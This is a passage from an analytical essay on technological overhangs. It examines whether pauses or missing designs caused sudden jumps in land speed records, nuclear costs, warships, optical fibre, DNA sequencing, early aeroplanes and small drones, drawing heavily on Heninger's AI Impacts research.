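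Bluebird is the best evidence that the rule caused some delay. Campbell's team had a gas turbine of more than 4,000 horsepower, closely related to a jet engine, and they used it to turn the wheels. A car driven by jet thrust could not have won him the official record. In Motor Sport's *Bluebird CN7*, the former racing-car designer Malcolm Oastler calls the project a national effort to maintain Britain's standing in the world, and describes the American jet cars as "backyard projects" built with surplus engines. The official record must therefore have mattered to Campbell's backers, so the team with the most industrial support had the strongest reason to obey the rule.

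On the other hand, the rule did not stop the amateurs. Nathan Ostich, a Californian doctor, began building the first pure jet record car, Flying Caduceus, in 1958, four years before the American jet class existed, and paid for it himself. Breedlove had Shell and Goodyear as sponsors before any federation had recognised his speed. The dates of Ostich's first runs are uncertain. Motor Sport has him at Bonneville in 1960, while GE Aerospace's *Life in the fast lane* puts the car's debut in 1962.

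The rule probably delayed the jet car by keeping the richest teams in wheel-driven cars, but it can't explain why no amateur started before 1958. The price of surplus engines might explain that. A dated record of what scrap dealers charged for a J47 during the 1950s would help settle how much of the delay was due to the rule and how much to the price.

The rule also allows something close to a swap test, because it kept the old design in use after the new engines arrived. Bluebird, with a turbine driving its wheels, reached 403 mph in July 1964, only 9 mph faster than Cobb's piston-engined car in 1947. Smithsonian magazine reports that Mickey Thompson had already driven 406.60 mph in one direction in 1960 with four V-8 piston engines, but he did not complete the second run he needed for a record. Bob and Bill Summers raised the record for driven wheels to 409 mph in 1965, and Motor Sport's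 *The four-year mile* notes that it stood until Don Vesco's turbine car reached 458 mph decades later.

The comparison is a little unfair to Bluebird, because Campbell crashed it in 1960 and rain spoiled the course in Australia. He had hoped for more than 450 mph, but even that is far below 601 mph. Turbine power helped the old design only slightly, because the tyres still had to push the car as well as carry it. The new design was no use without a jet or rocket engine. Most of the gain therefore required both the new engine and the new design.

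### Nuclear costs and the three-year trend

The decades-old restriction on US nuclear power has never fully ended, so Heninger looked at what people expect to happen if it does. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until, by his account, increasing safety regulation reversed the trend and made each new plant cost more than the last. Advocates of nuclear power argue that more reasonable rules could cut construction costs about tenfold, to their 1960s level. They don't claim that costs would fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now, which Heninger calculated would make a reactor about a million times cheaper than it is today.

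His other figures show where the million comes from. He fitted a line to the costs of 1963 to 1966, and between 2000 and 2023 that line falls another hundredfold, or about 18% a year. At that rate, costs would fall about 90,000-fold over the 57 years from 1966 to 2023. Today's costs would also have to fall tenfold to get back to 1960s levels, which brings the total close to a million, so a plant that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10,000.

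Nobody expects that, but the example is weaker than it looks. Heninger extended a trend line from three years of data across a period 19 times as long, and he admits that costs probably wouldn't have followed it for that long anyway. So it is reasonable to reject the line without rejecting catch-up growth. Advocates' expectations are also only forecasts, since the United States hasn't lifted the rules to test them.

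The years he chose were also unusual, because in the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices to attract customers and lost a lot of money on them. Some of the apparent fall in cost may have been a fall in prices.

The cost data come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), in which Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. US costs rose steeply after the 1960s, but costs in several other countries rose much less, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

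In a sharp reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected to the use of overnight costs, which leave out the cost of delay. If a utility borrows at 7% and spends evenly, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 57% to one that takes twelve. They also objected to the inclusion of early experimental and demonstration reactors. The second objection matters more for an overhang, because small and expensive first reactors make the next few years look like rapid progress. A forecaster may then expect costs to return to that trend.

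### Better reactors that nobody had practice in building

Some of Heninger's readers drew the opposite conclusion from the nuclear example. One argued that nuclear power has an overhang of unused designs, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors and utilities have mostly not built them. This reader expected that if governments held nuclear power only to the safety standard they apply to other power sources, it would grow slowly at first, while companies rebuilt the industry from scratch, and then faster. Costs would never fall a millionfold, because a reactor can't be cheaper than the materials in it.

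Heninger and this reader agree that costs would not return to the trend line, but disagree about whether a smaller recovery would count as an overhang. Reactor designs have accumulated, but hardware has not, and the suppliers and trained workers needed to build new reactors became scarcer during the slump.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how expensive it can be to resume building reactors after a long pause. No company started building a new reactor in the United States between the late 1970s and 2013. When Georgia Power and its partners added two reactors at Vogtle, they chose a newer Westinghouse design with simpler safety systems. The pressure vessels came from South Korea, and few American crews had ever built a reactor. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, during construction. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead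 of the expected $14 billion.

Newer plans budget more for the first reactor than for later ones. In May 2025 Ontario's government approved C$20.9 billion for four small reactors at Darlington, including C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and C$1.6 billion for systems that all four will share. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than for the first. Vogtle is a good reason not to trust budgets, but these do fit the reader's prediction that the first unit would cost more than later ones.

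Closed plants come closer to an overhang in the strict sense, because the machines already exist. In August 2025 Palisades, a Michigan plant that had shut in 2022, became the first US nuclear plant to regain operating status after its owner had started to decommission it, but workers had to repair corroded tubes in its steam generators. Only a few other closed US plants are in good enough condition to plan a restart, and closed plants deteriorate over time, unlike a stock of chips.

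### Warships and alcohol

A reader of Heninger's post proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another example of a pause. The treaty more or less stopped the great powers from building new battleships until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft and their engines kept improving. By the reader's figures, the US Navy's total tonnage rose from about 2 million in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945, and its aircraft carrier strength, counting a small carrier as 30% of a large one, rose about eightfold.

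Heninger looked into this and found tonnage data for many navies from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Bean, who writes the naval history blog *Naval Gazing*, then persuaded him not to trust the data. The totals combine warships with supply ships and ships in service with ships in reserve, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

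Better data might not have helped, since a country's tonnage mostly depends on how much it decides to spend on its navy. Bean pointed out that the Americans built so many carriers because they were at war. He thought that with neither the treaty nor the war, they would have had at most thirty large carriers in 1945. The treaty wasn't a clean pause either. Italy misreported the weight of its ships, Britain exploited a loophole, and American designers improved the performance of ships within the weight limits. The reader's strongest point was that aircraft, which the treaty had not stopped, made the new carriers far more useful.

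In theory, Prohibition seems a more likely case of overhang. The United States banned alcoholic drinks nationally from 1920 to 1933. During the ban, American factories became much more efficient, and distillers and brewers in other countries kept working, so legal producers could have returned with much lower costs.

Heninger could not find out whether they did, because officials changed how they reported prices and he found no series for drinks that covered both periods. According to a 1991 paper by Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which makes a sudden large fall in costs unlikely. This evidence is indirect, since the country was also in the Depression and people's habits may have changed, so the case adds very little in either direction.

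### Why overhangs may be rare

Heninger calls his explanations speculative. The first is that bans tend to last. The groups that won a temporary ban are usually still active when it is about to expire, and they now only have to defend an existing law, against an industry that has less money. Governments also tend to replace a ban with milder restrictions rather than none. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

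He also cites a 2023 preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on US state referendums decided by small margins. The share of the policies still in force fell to about 40% within a few decades and was about the same a century later. The study supports the claim that a five-year ban may well last longer than five years, but not the idea that new restrictions are usually permanent.

His other explanations, already covered among the tests, are that a ban drives away money and skilled people and that it removes customers for the hardware. Even a temporary ban can scare off investors, because new technologies often make no profit and depend on belief in a large future payoff. Nuclear power suffered from both problems, because many of its suppliers and specialists had little other work in the industry once utilities stopped ordering reactors.

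If bans rarely end, we will rarely see an overhang released, but that doesn't tell us what would happen if a ban did end. Lost money, lost skills and weaker demand for hardware would make the jump smaller even after a complete repeal. Of these explanations, only the last three matter for a law with a firm end date. One reader accepted that pauses hardly ever happen but still thought a large jump would be very likely after one, and Heninger's search does little to refute this.

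The land speed record had almost none of these problems. Once the war ended, no law kept drivers off the salt flats. A serious attempt was cheap enough for a doctor to begin with his own money. Air forces kept buying jet engines, and aircraft companies kept training engineers whom a record team might hire. Even so, no jet car beat Cobb's speed until 1963. How far the same explanations apply to AI depends largely on who would keep buying the chips.

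## Optical fibre and DNA sequencing: jumps that came from new designs

Optical fibre and DNA sequencing both improved slowly and then jumped, though no war or law had interrupted work on either. Heninger set the fibre graph aside for this reason. Each technology mainly lacked a better design, and good figures exist from before and after that design arrived.

### How much data, and how far

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light through a thin strand of glass. As the light travels, it gets weaker and the pulses spread out (dispersion) until neighbouring pulses run together. Before the 1990s, engineers dealt with both problems by placing repeaters along the cable. Each repeater turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with its own laser.

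Repeaters were expensive, so a good system carried many bits a second and needed few of them. The usual measure of progress multiplies the two:

bandwidth-distance product = bit rate × distance before the signal needs a repeater

A system that carries 2 gigabits (2 billion bits) a second with a repeater every 50 km scores 100 gigabit-kilometres a second.

| System | What was new | Bit rate and distance | Product (gigabit-km a second) |
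|---|---|---|---|
| Copper coaxial cable, 1975 | – | 0.274 gigabits, 1 km | 0.27 |
| First generation, 1980 | Glass fibre, infrared light at 0.85 micrometres | 0.045 gigabits, 10 km | 0.45 |
| Second generation, 1987 | Light at 1.3 micrometres, much thinner fibre core | 1.7 gigabits, 50 km | 85 |
| Third generation, 1985 (laboratory) | Light at 1.55 micrometres, purer lasers or altered fibre | 4 gigabits, 100 km | 400 |
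| Fourth generation, 1994 (laboratory) | Amplifiers, dispersion compensation, many wavelengths | 16 × 2.5 gigabits, 1,420 km | 56,800 |
| Fourth generation, 1999 (laboratory) | More and faster channels | 50 × 10 gigabits, 4,000 km | About 2 million |

The last two rows come from experiments that Laser Focus World reported at the time. Laboratory results are some years ahead of commercial systems, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

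The first three generations differed mostly in the wavelength of the light. At 0.85 micrometres the glass lost about half the light every kilometre, but at 1.55 micrometres it lost only about 5%. Each change of wavelength needed new lasers and detectors. Performance rose quickly after each change, then levelled off as engineers approached the limits of the new design. A plot of each generation's performance is therefore an S-curve. Together, these curves make up the long-run trend, a doubling about once a year from 1975 to 2000.

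### Three changes at once

By the late 1980s, switching to another colour of light could no longer improve optical fibre systems. The glass already lost almost as little light as physics allows, and the speed of electronics limited how fast a single laser could send pulses. The fourth generation of systems got past these limits with three changes.

- **Optical amplifiers**, which arrived in 1989, are lengths of fibre containing the element erbium. A small laser supplies them with energy, and they make passing light several hundred times brighter without turning it into electricity.
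- **Dispersion compensation** reverses the spreading of the pulses. An amplifier brightens a blurred pulse but leaves it blurred, so without repeaters the blur builds up over the whole route.
- **Wavelength-division multiplexing** sends many slightly different colours down one fibre, each carrying its own data.

The changes depended on one another. With the old repeaters, a cable carrying sixteen colours of light would have needed sixteen of them at every site, whereas one amplifier can boost all the colours together. According to *Terabit-per-Second Fiber Optical Communication Becomes Practical*, the amplifier works across about 3 terahertz of bandwidth. That is far more than one channel can use, and enough for 60 channels at the 50-gigahertz spacing that later became standard.

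The amount of data one fibre could carry in the laboratory then rose about 400-fold in six years, doubling roughly every eight months and passing 1,000 gigabits a second in 1996. Commercial systems went from 2.5 gigabits a second in 1990 to as much as 80 by the end of 1995.

Heninger argued in his AI Impacts post that this step came later than the others and was larger because it needed three simultaneous changes. That is broadly convincing, but the product of bit rate and distance could rise without all three changes arriving together. In 1991 researchers sent 5 gigabits a second over 14,300 km by passing the signal repeatedly around a loop of fibre with amplifiers. The product was 71,500 gigabit-kilometres per second, higher than in the sixteen-channel experiment three years later. *Terabit-per-Second* also counts amplifiers as the fourth generation and multiple wavelengths as the fifth,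 so whether there was one big step or two depends partly on how the generations are numbered.

The leap was also modest compared with the long-run trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no advance in the fibre series equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts has since found errors on the page, but thinks the page's overall conclusion probably holds.

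Cheaper hardware would not have ended the wait sooner. A telephone company with a bigger budget in 1988 could have laid more cables, but it could not have made each fibre carry much more. Glass made since 1979 already had unused capacity, because it could carry far more than anyone knew how to send through it. The amplifiers and the devices for combining and separating colours still had to be developed, so the plentiful glass made the jump bigger but did not make it happen sooner.

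### From $7 million to $47,000 a genome

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical letters. A human genome has about three billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funded. Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio give the full cost data in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Date | Cost per genome | Cost per million letters read |
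|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | $5,292 |
| April 2004 | $20.4 million | $1,136 |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $397 |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million | $102 |
| April 2008 | $1.4 million | $15 |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $3.81 |
| January 2010 | $46,800 | $0.52 |
| April 2012 | $5,900 | $0.07 |
| April 2015 | $4,200 | $0.05 |
| July 2015 | $1,400 | $0.015 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $0.006 |

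The figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, the standard method since the 1970s, and those from January 2008 are for massively parallel sequencing. The cost halved about every 28 months in the three and a half years before the change. It then fell 21-fold in one year, a drop that would have taken about ten years at the earlier rate.

Increased funding does not explain the drop. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002 and was about $123 million in 2008. Yet in 2008 the centres produced about seven times as much sequence as in all the previous years since 2001 combined.

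The fall in NHGRI's cost series looks sudden partly because the series left out new sequencing machines until 2008, although they were already on sale in 2005. If it had averaged old and new machines together, the fall would probably have started earlier and been more gradual.

However, the cost per genome understates the improvement in the machines. The new machines read shorter pieces of DNA, so NHGRI assumed they had to read each letter 30 times, compared with 6 for Sanger sequencing. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost of reading a million letters fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold.

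### What the new machines did differently

In Sanger sequencing, technicians break the DNA into fragments and insert them into bacteria, which copy them as they multiply. They pick out a colony, extract its DNA and run a chemical reaction that makes partial copies, each stopping at a random letter. A coloured dye marks the last letter of each copy. The copies then pass through a thin tube, shortest first, and a laser reads their colours. Each tube handles one fragment at a time, and a machine had at most 384 tubes.

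Massively parallel sequencing replaced nearly all of this. In the version sold by Illumina, which soon dominated the market, it works as follows:

1. Technicians break up the DNA and attach a short standard sequence to the ends of every fragment. No bacteria are needed.
2. The fragments stick to a glass surface, where a chemical reaction copies each one about a thousand times on the spot, forming a tiny cluster.
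3. The machine washes dyed letters over the surface, and every cluster takes up the one that matches its next position.
4. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which letter it took up.
5. The machine removes the dye and repeats the cycle.

A single surface can hold hundreds of millions of clusters, and one wash of chemicals treats them all, so the chemicals cost very little per fragment.

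However, early reads from the new machines were much shorter than Sanger reads and at least ten times less accurate per letter. Short reads are hard to assemble without a reference. But the Human Genome Project had used Sanger sequencing to finish a reference genome in 2003, so software could match each read to its place in a known sequence.

### How much did cheap cameras and computers contribute?

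A sequencing machine that takes millions of pictures and turns them into DNA letters depends on digital cameras and computers, both of which improved for reasons unrelated to DNA. Perhaps the new method could not have become practical until they were cheap.

In a swap test, a better camera on a Sanger machine would have achieved little, because the costly part was handling every fragment separately. It is harder to judge how the new chemistry would have done with the cameras and computers of 1995. It might have worked on fewer clusters at a time, but it might also have been too slow and expensive to compete.

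Cheaper computers explain little of the fall in sequencing costs. NHGRI compares its cost figures with Moore's law, here meaning a doubling of computing power every two years. Between October 2007 and January 2010, computing at that rate would have become 2.2 times cheaper, while sequencing a genome became 153 times cheaper. Even if computing had been the whole cost, cheaper computers would account for only about 16% of the fall on a log scale. The true share must be smaller, because the figures also include labour and chemicals and leave out most of the computing, such as informatics equipment and later analysis.

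Cheap cameras and computers were probably necessary for the new method, and they may have determined whether it became practical in 2005 or a few years earlier or later. A steady fall in camera prices can cause a sudden switch once it makes a new method slightly cheaper than the old one. But it can't explain most of the drop in sequencing costs. After the switch, they fell another 65-fold in two years, much faster than camera prices.

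### The price since 2022

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), which republishes NHGRI's related data on cost per letter, also ends that year. More recent prices come mainly from companies that sell the machines. Illumina (2025) gives a price of around $200 per genome. If this were comparable with NHGRI's $562, the cost would have halved about every 26 months since 2022, close to the pace in the last years of Sanger sequencing. But NHGRI's figure includes labour, equipment and overheads, which a vendor's price may not.

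A rival, Ultima Genomics, claims a price of $80 per genome, according to The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*. One customer's account gives this some support. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes sequencing about 900 human samples in late 2025 for the same cost as a genotyping array, a usually cheaper test that checks only preselected positions. Illumina objects that Ultima measures its accuracy on a version of the genome with 4.2% left out. Illumina has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the cheapest genomes may not be quite equivalent to more expensive ones.

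### The same shape from different causes

Particle accelerators show the same pattern over a longer period. Heninger found three S-curves in the record energy of particle collisions, running from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each slowed as its design gave diminishing returns, and a new design started the next. The dates roughly match the cyclotron, the synchrotron and the collider. Colliders reach higher energies because two beams meet head-on, so the useful collision energy grows in proportion to the beams' energy. When a very fast beam hits a stationary target, it grows only with the square root of the beam's energy, so a beam with a hundred times the energy gives collisions only ten times as energetic.

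Stacked S-curves look like a smooth trend when each new design arrives as the previous one levels off. If a design arrives late, the curve flattens and then jumps, even if no hardware has built up in the meantime. Someone who saw only the curve could easily mistake the jump for catch-up growth.

Larger scale can also cause a sudden drop in cost. The cost of sequencing a genome fell by less than a third between April 2012 and April 2015, then by two thirds in the next three months. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the chemistry had hardly changed, and the gain came from a new Illumina system that ran many machines in parallel. Illumina had few serious competitors by then, so its pricing may also have affected the cost.

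Progress can also stall for lack of buyers. Investors poured money into telecommunications in the late 1990s, and the market collapsed in 2000. Suppliers still offered systems that could send 1,000 gigabits a second, but nobody was buying. According to AI Impacts, the capacity of transatlantic cables grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about 15 years. Working equipment was already on sale, so neither research nor the price of hardware was the main obstacle.

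What people were doing during the flat stretch is more informative. In the late 1980s, laboratories around the world were trying to extend the range of optical fibre, and before 2008 NHGRI's centres were spending more than $100 million a year. Slow progress by many well-funded people suggests a research bottleneck. During the war, by contrast, hardly anyone was trying to break the land speed record.

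### What would have given warning

The best warnings of a jump came from measurements of the new design rather than from the trend of the old one. For fibre, they came from the first amplifiers in 1989 and the loop experiment of 1991, several years before systems with many wavelengths went on sale. Physics also indicated roughly how large the jump could be, since the low-loss range of the glass had room for about 250 channels at the later standard spacing, while commercial systems used one.

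DNA sequencing gave clearer signs that a drop in cost was coming. In 2004 NHGRI began funding new methods, aiming to cut the cost of a genome to $100,000 within five years. Its own cost series shows that this target was nearly met, at $108,000 in July 2009. In 2005 two groups published practical versions of the new method that could already compete with Sanger sequencing on cost. In August 2007, months before the curve dropped, NHGRI awarded more than $15 million in further grants (NHGRI, 2007). A forecaster who extended the Sanger trend would have missed both these signs and the drop.

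But a promising prototype does not always lead to a jump. In the 1980s many laboratories were developing more sensitive receivers to extend the range of fibre, but companies postponed them when amplifiers solved the problem more simply, and the receivers became important only two decades later. In sequencing, researchers hoped to shrink the Sanger method onto a chip, but the chips did not displace the new machines. A funding target by itself is weak evidence that a jump is coming, and a working machine with a measured cost is much better evidence.

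The next candidate is sequencing by expansion, a Roche method that Biocompare describes as converting DNA into a much longer molecule, which is easier to read electrically as it passes through a tiny pore. It can be checked the same way, by comparing what independent laboratories pay per genome on Roche's machines with what they pay now for the same accuracy.

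## The aeroplane and the small drone: control research and cheap components

Aeroplanes and small drones both use components that other industries improved. Car makers were building light petrol engines before anyone flew with one, and the makers of cars, game consoles and phones had made motion sensors cheap before most people had seen a drone. The drone's dates fit fairly well with the idea that it appeared once its parts were good enough, but the aeroplane's dates do not.

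### Twelve horsepower against fifty-two

Jason Crawford wrote on Roots of Progress that aeroplanes were not possible before the internal combustion engine. Octave Chanute, an engineer who built gliders, told a Chicago audience in 1901 that fellow engineers who looked into flight had soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. But he said the best steam engines had dropped from 60 pounds per horsepower around 1886 to 10 by 1901, and gas engines, which had been much heavier, had dropped to between 12.5 and 15.

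Chanute was introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). Wright thought wings and engines were already good enough, and the unsolved problem was how to balance and steer. He pointed to an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground about eight years earlier but failed because nobody could control it.

In late 1902 Wilbur and Orville Wright asked manufacturers for a motor that gave 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds, as Orville recalls in the brothers' *The Early History of the Airplane*. Most firms were too busy to build one, so the brothers and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built their own. They had it running on a test block six weeks after starting the design. The finished engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds, then about 12.

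The Wright brothers' main American rival, Samuel Langley, had a much better engine. Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was building a full-size aircraft called the Aerodrome, and his assistant Charles Manly made its engine.

| Engine | Horsepower | Weight (pounds) | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | – | – | 60 |
| What the Wrights asked for, 1902 | 8 | 200 at most | 25 |
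| What the Wrights built, 1903 | 12 | 140–180 | 12–15 |
| Manly's engine for Langley | 52–53 | 125–151 | 2.4–2.9 |

The figure for the Wright engine's weight comes from Leonard Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971). Sources differ on the weight of Manly's engine. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* gives 125 pounds, while a technical note, *Fabricated-steel engine construction*, gives 151. The engine was exceptional at either weight, and according to Google Arts & Culture, no engine had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906.

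Langley's aircraft weighed about 850 pounds with its pilot and the Wrights' about 750, so Langley had roughly four times as much power per pound. His team launched the Aerodrome from a houseboat on the Potomac River in October and again in December 1903, and it fell into the water both times. Nine days after the second attempt, the Wrights made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

Hobbs warns against comparing the two engines as feats of engineering, because the Wrights wanted an engine that was cheap and quick to build, while Manly wanted the lightest one he could make. That is fair to Manly, but the Wrights' weaker engine was still enough for flight, so Langley's problem can't have been the lack of a better engine.

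More money would not have helped him much either. Hiram Maxim, who built a huge steam-powered machine in the 1890s, spent $100,000 before giving up, and the War Department gave Langley $50,000. The Wrights' bicycle shop brought in at most $3,000 a year. If the cost of engines had been the main obstacle, one of the richer teams would probably have flown first.

### Why Langley's power did not help

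Langley blamed the launching gear, and witnesses saw it catch on the aircraft. Several later groups of engineers concluded that the aircraft was too weak anyway. In 2004 two researchers at the University of Toronto tested models of its wings in a wind tunnel and found that the real wings would have twisted at launch and broken their supports.

In Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, Smithsonian curator Peter Jakab explains that Langley's full-size aircraft failed structurally because he had built it by enlarging a model about fourfold. The 25-pound steam-powered model had flown in 1896, but the loads on an aircraft grow faster than its size, so a structure strong enough for the model was too weak for the larger aircraft. Jakab adds that the pilot had little means of steering, since the tail moved only up and down and the rudder had little effect in the middle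 of the body. According to Monash University, Langley had spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses of carrying a person.

Glenn Curtiss's 1914 trials of the Aerodrome came close to a swap test. Curtiss, an aircraft builder, took the machine out of storage, put it on floats, strengthened its wings and made more than thirty changes in all. Manly's engine, by then producing only about 35 horsepower, lifted it for hops of up to 150 feet. With a new 80-horsepower engine it flew as far as 20 miles, but no pilot could turn it by more than a few degrees. When the team put back one of the original wing supports, the rear wings folded up.

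More power therefore got Langley's design into the air, but only after other people had strengthened it, and even then they could barely steer it. Curtiss wanted the trials to show that an earlier machine could have flown, because the Wrights were suing him over their patent. Given that motive, the Aerodrome's inability to turn is fairly convincing evidence that its design lacked adequate control.

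### What the Wrights' research added

The three ways an aircraft can rotate are roll (side to side), pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right). Earlier glider pilots kept their balance by shifting their weight. The Wrights thought this would not work on larger machines, because the force of the wind grows with the size of the wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. They decided to use the force of the wind for balance instead. Cables twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose, and a small movable surface in front controlled pitch.

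Yaw took longer to solve. In 1901 the Wrights found that the more steeply angled wing also dragged more, which slowed that side and could turn the glider the wrong way. A fixed vertical fin made this worse. They solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the wing twisting. The aircraft still sometimes rolled over in tight turns, and they didn't fully fix that until September 1905, almost two years after the first powered flights.

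They also found that the published tables of lift were unreliable. Their 1901 glider had nearly twice the wing area of the previous one but produced far less lift than the tables predicted. They built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, which confirmed that their new tables were accurate and that the controls worked.

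The third piece of research was on propellers. The Wrights had hoped to borrow the theory from marine engineers, who turned out to have only rules of thumb. After months of argument, the brothers worked out how to treat a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. This partly made up for their modest engine, since with propellers like Langley's they would have needed about 16 horsepower to get the push they got from 12. No engine, however powerful, could have made up for a lack of controls.

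### Could they have flown in 1886?

A steam engine of that year would probably have been too heavy for the Wrights' aeroplane. At Chanute's figure, an 8-horsepower engine would have weighed 480 pounds. The Wrights first planned on about 600 pounds for the whole aircraft, including the pilot, which would have left only 120 pounds for the pilot, wings, frame and propellers.

If the lightest steam engines improved at a steady rate between Chanute's two dates, they reached the Wrights' 25 pounds per horsepower in about 1893. This is a rough estimate from two points, and Chanute doesn't make clear whether his weights included boilers, water and fuel. But it agrees with other evidence. Maxim's machine lifted itself at about that time, and Langley argued in *Langley Experiments Means* that existing steam and other heat engines had more than enough power. With propellers as poor as Langley's, the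 engine could have weighed no more than about 19 pounds per horsepower, which the same trend reaches in about 1896.

Crawford is roughly right that flight needed a new kind of engine, although steam might have worked. But engines seem to have been good enough for seven to ten years before the Wrights flew, and the Wrights spent only a couple of months of their project on the engine. Research was therefore the bottleneck during those seven to ten years.

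The two obstacles were partly connected. Gliders don't need engines, so in principle somebody could have solved the control problem decades earlier. But engineers who thought a workable motor was out of reach had little reason to try, and those who did try got little practice. Wilbur Wright estimated that Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of the 1890s, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Lighter engines may have sped up the research by persuading people that it was worth doing, but it is hard to tell how much from one invention.

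### Why a small quadcopter needs electronics

A quadcopter has four rotors, and it climbs and steers by changing their speeds. The idea is almost as old as the aeroplane. In 1907 Louis and Jacques Breguet and Charles Richet built a four-rotor machine in France that rose just off the ground while a man steadied each corner. George de Bothezat's machine for the US Army made about a hundred flights from 1922, only a few metres up. Étienne Oehmichen flew another around a one-kilometre circuit in 1924. These machines were hard to control, and engineers moved on to helicopters with a single large rotor.

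Smaller quadcopters are harder to control. If two machines have the same proportions, a given percentage imbalance between the rotors tips the smaller one faster, in inverse proportion to its width. This is because lift rises with the cube of the width and leverage with the width, while resistance to turning rises with the fifth power.

If a slight mismatch between the motors of a drone half a metre wide makes its tilt accelerate by 200 degrees per second every second, the drone tilts 1 degree in a tenth of a second and 25 degrees in half a second. The same mismatch would tilt a machine 20 metres wide by less than 1 degree in half a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, and would have to correct roll, pitch and yaw at the same time throughout the flight.

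A small computer called a flight controller does this instead. Gyroscopes measure how fast the drone is rotating, and accelerometers help to show which way is down. Hundreds of times a second, the controller compares the drone's rotation with what the pilot has asked for and adjusts the motors:

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

P, I and D are numbers that someone tunes for each drone. Engineers have used this rule since the 1920s, when they applied it to steering ships. In 1900, Langley's workshop tested an automatic control in which a swinging pendulum opened a steam valve that moved the tail. But a pendulum also swings when an aircraft speeds up or slows down, so it can't reliably measure tilt. A drone needs gyroscopes that are light and cheap.

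It also needs a good battery. A 1.2-kilogram quadcopter might use 180 watts to hover. A 300-gram nickel-cadmium battery, holding about 50 watt-hours per kilogram, would keep it up for five minutes, and a lithium battery with three times the energy would keep it up for fifteen. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991, and laptops and phones later created a far bigger market for them than drones did.

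### From a $10,000 gyroscope to a $7 chip

Most of the familiar price figures come from Chris Anderson, who co-founded the drone maker 3D Robotics. He started the hobby website DIY Drones in 2007 after fitting a robotics kit to a toy plane with his children. In about February 2015, he told Gizmodo Australia that a decade earlier a single gyroscope was the size of a lunchbox and cost $10,000, while a thumbnail-sized chip with nine sensors now cost $7.

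| Date | Item | Price |
|---|---|---|
| About 2005 | One gyroscope, as Anderson remembered it | $10,000 |
| About 2007 | Complete commercial autopilot | $800–5,000 |
| March 2013 | DIY Drones autopilot | $129 |
| About February 2015 | Nine motion sensors on a chip | $7 |
| About February 2015 | Iris+ quadcopter with battery and controller | $750 |

The first and last sensor prices misleadingly imply that the price per sensor fell almost 13,000-fold in ten years. In an excerpt on DIY Drones, Anderson recalls noticing how cheap gyroscopes were getting at a time when whole autopilots, including sensors, cost as little as $800. His $10,000 gyroscope must have been much more precise than most drones needed, and cheap ones were on sale within about two years of the date he gives.

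Autopilot prices are a better guide. Robohub's *Chris Anderson, Marc Raibert and Steven Cousins at Engadget Expand Event* (2013) gives the $129 price. The cheapest commercial autopilot cost six times as much in about 2007, so the price halved every 2.3 years on average.

### Did phones pay for the sensors?

The usual explanation is that phone makers developed the components small drones needed. DroneLife (2015) credits the smartphone boom with bringing tiny silicon-based mechanical sensors to maturity, along with GPS chips suited to small devices. Discover's *Will Amateur Controlled Drones Take Over the Skies* adds processors, camera parts and batteries. Anderson makes the same argument in the Robohub report, and most versions of it originate with him, so they are not independent evidence.

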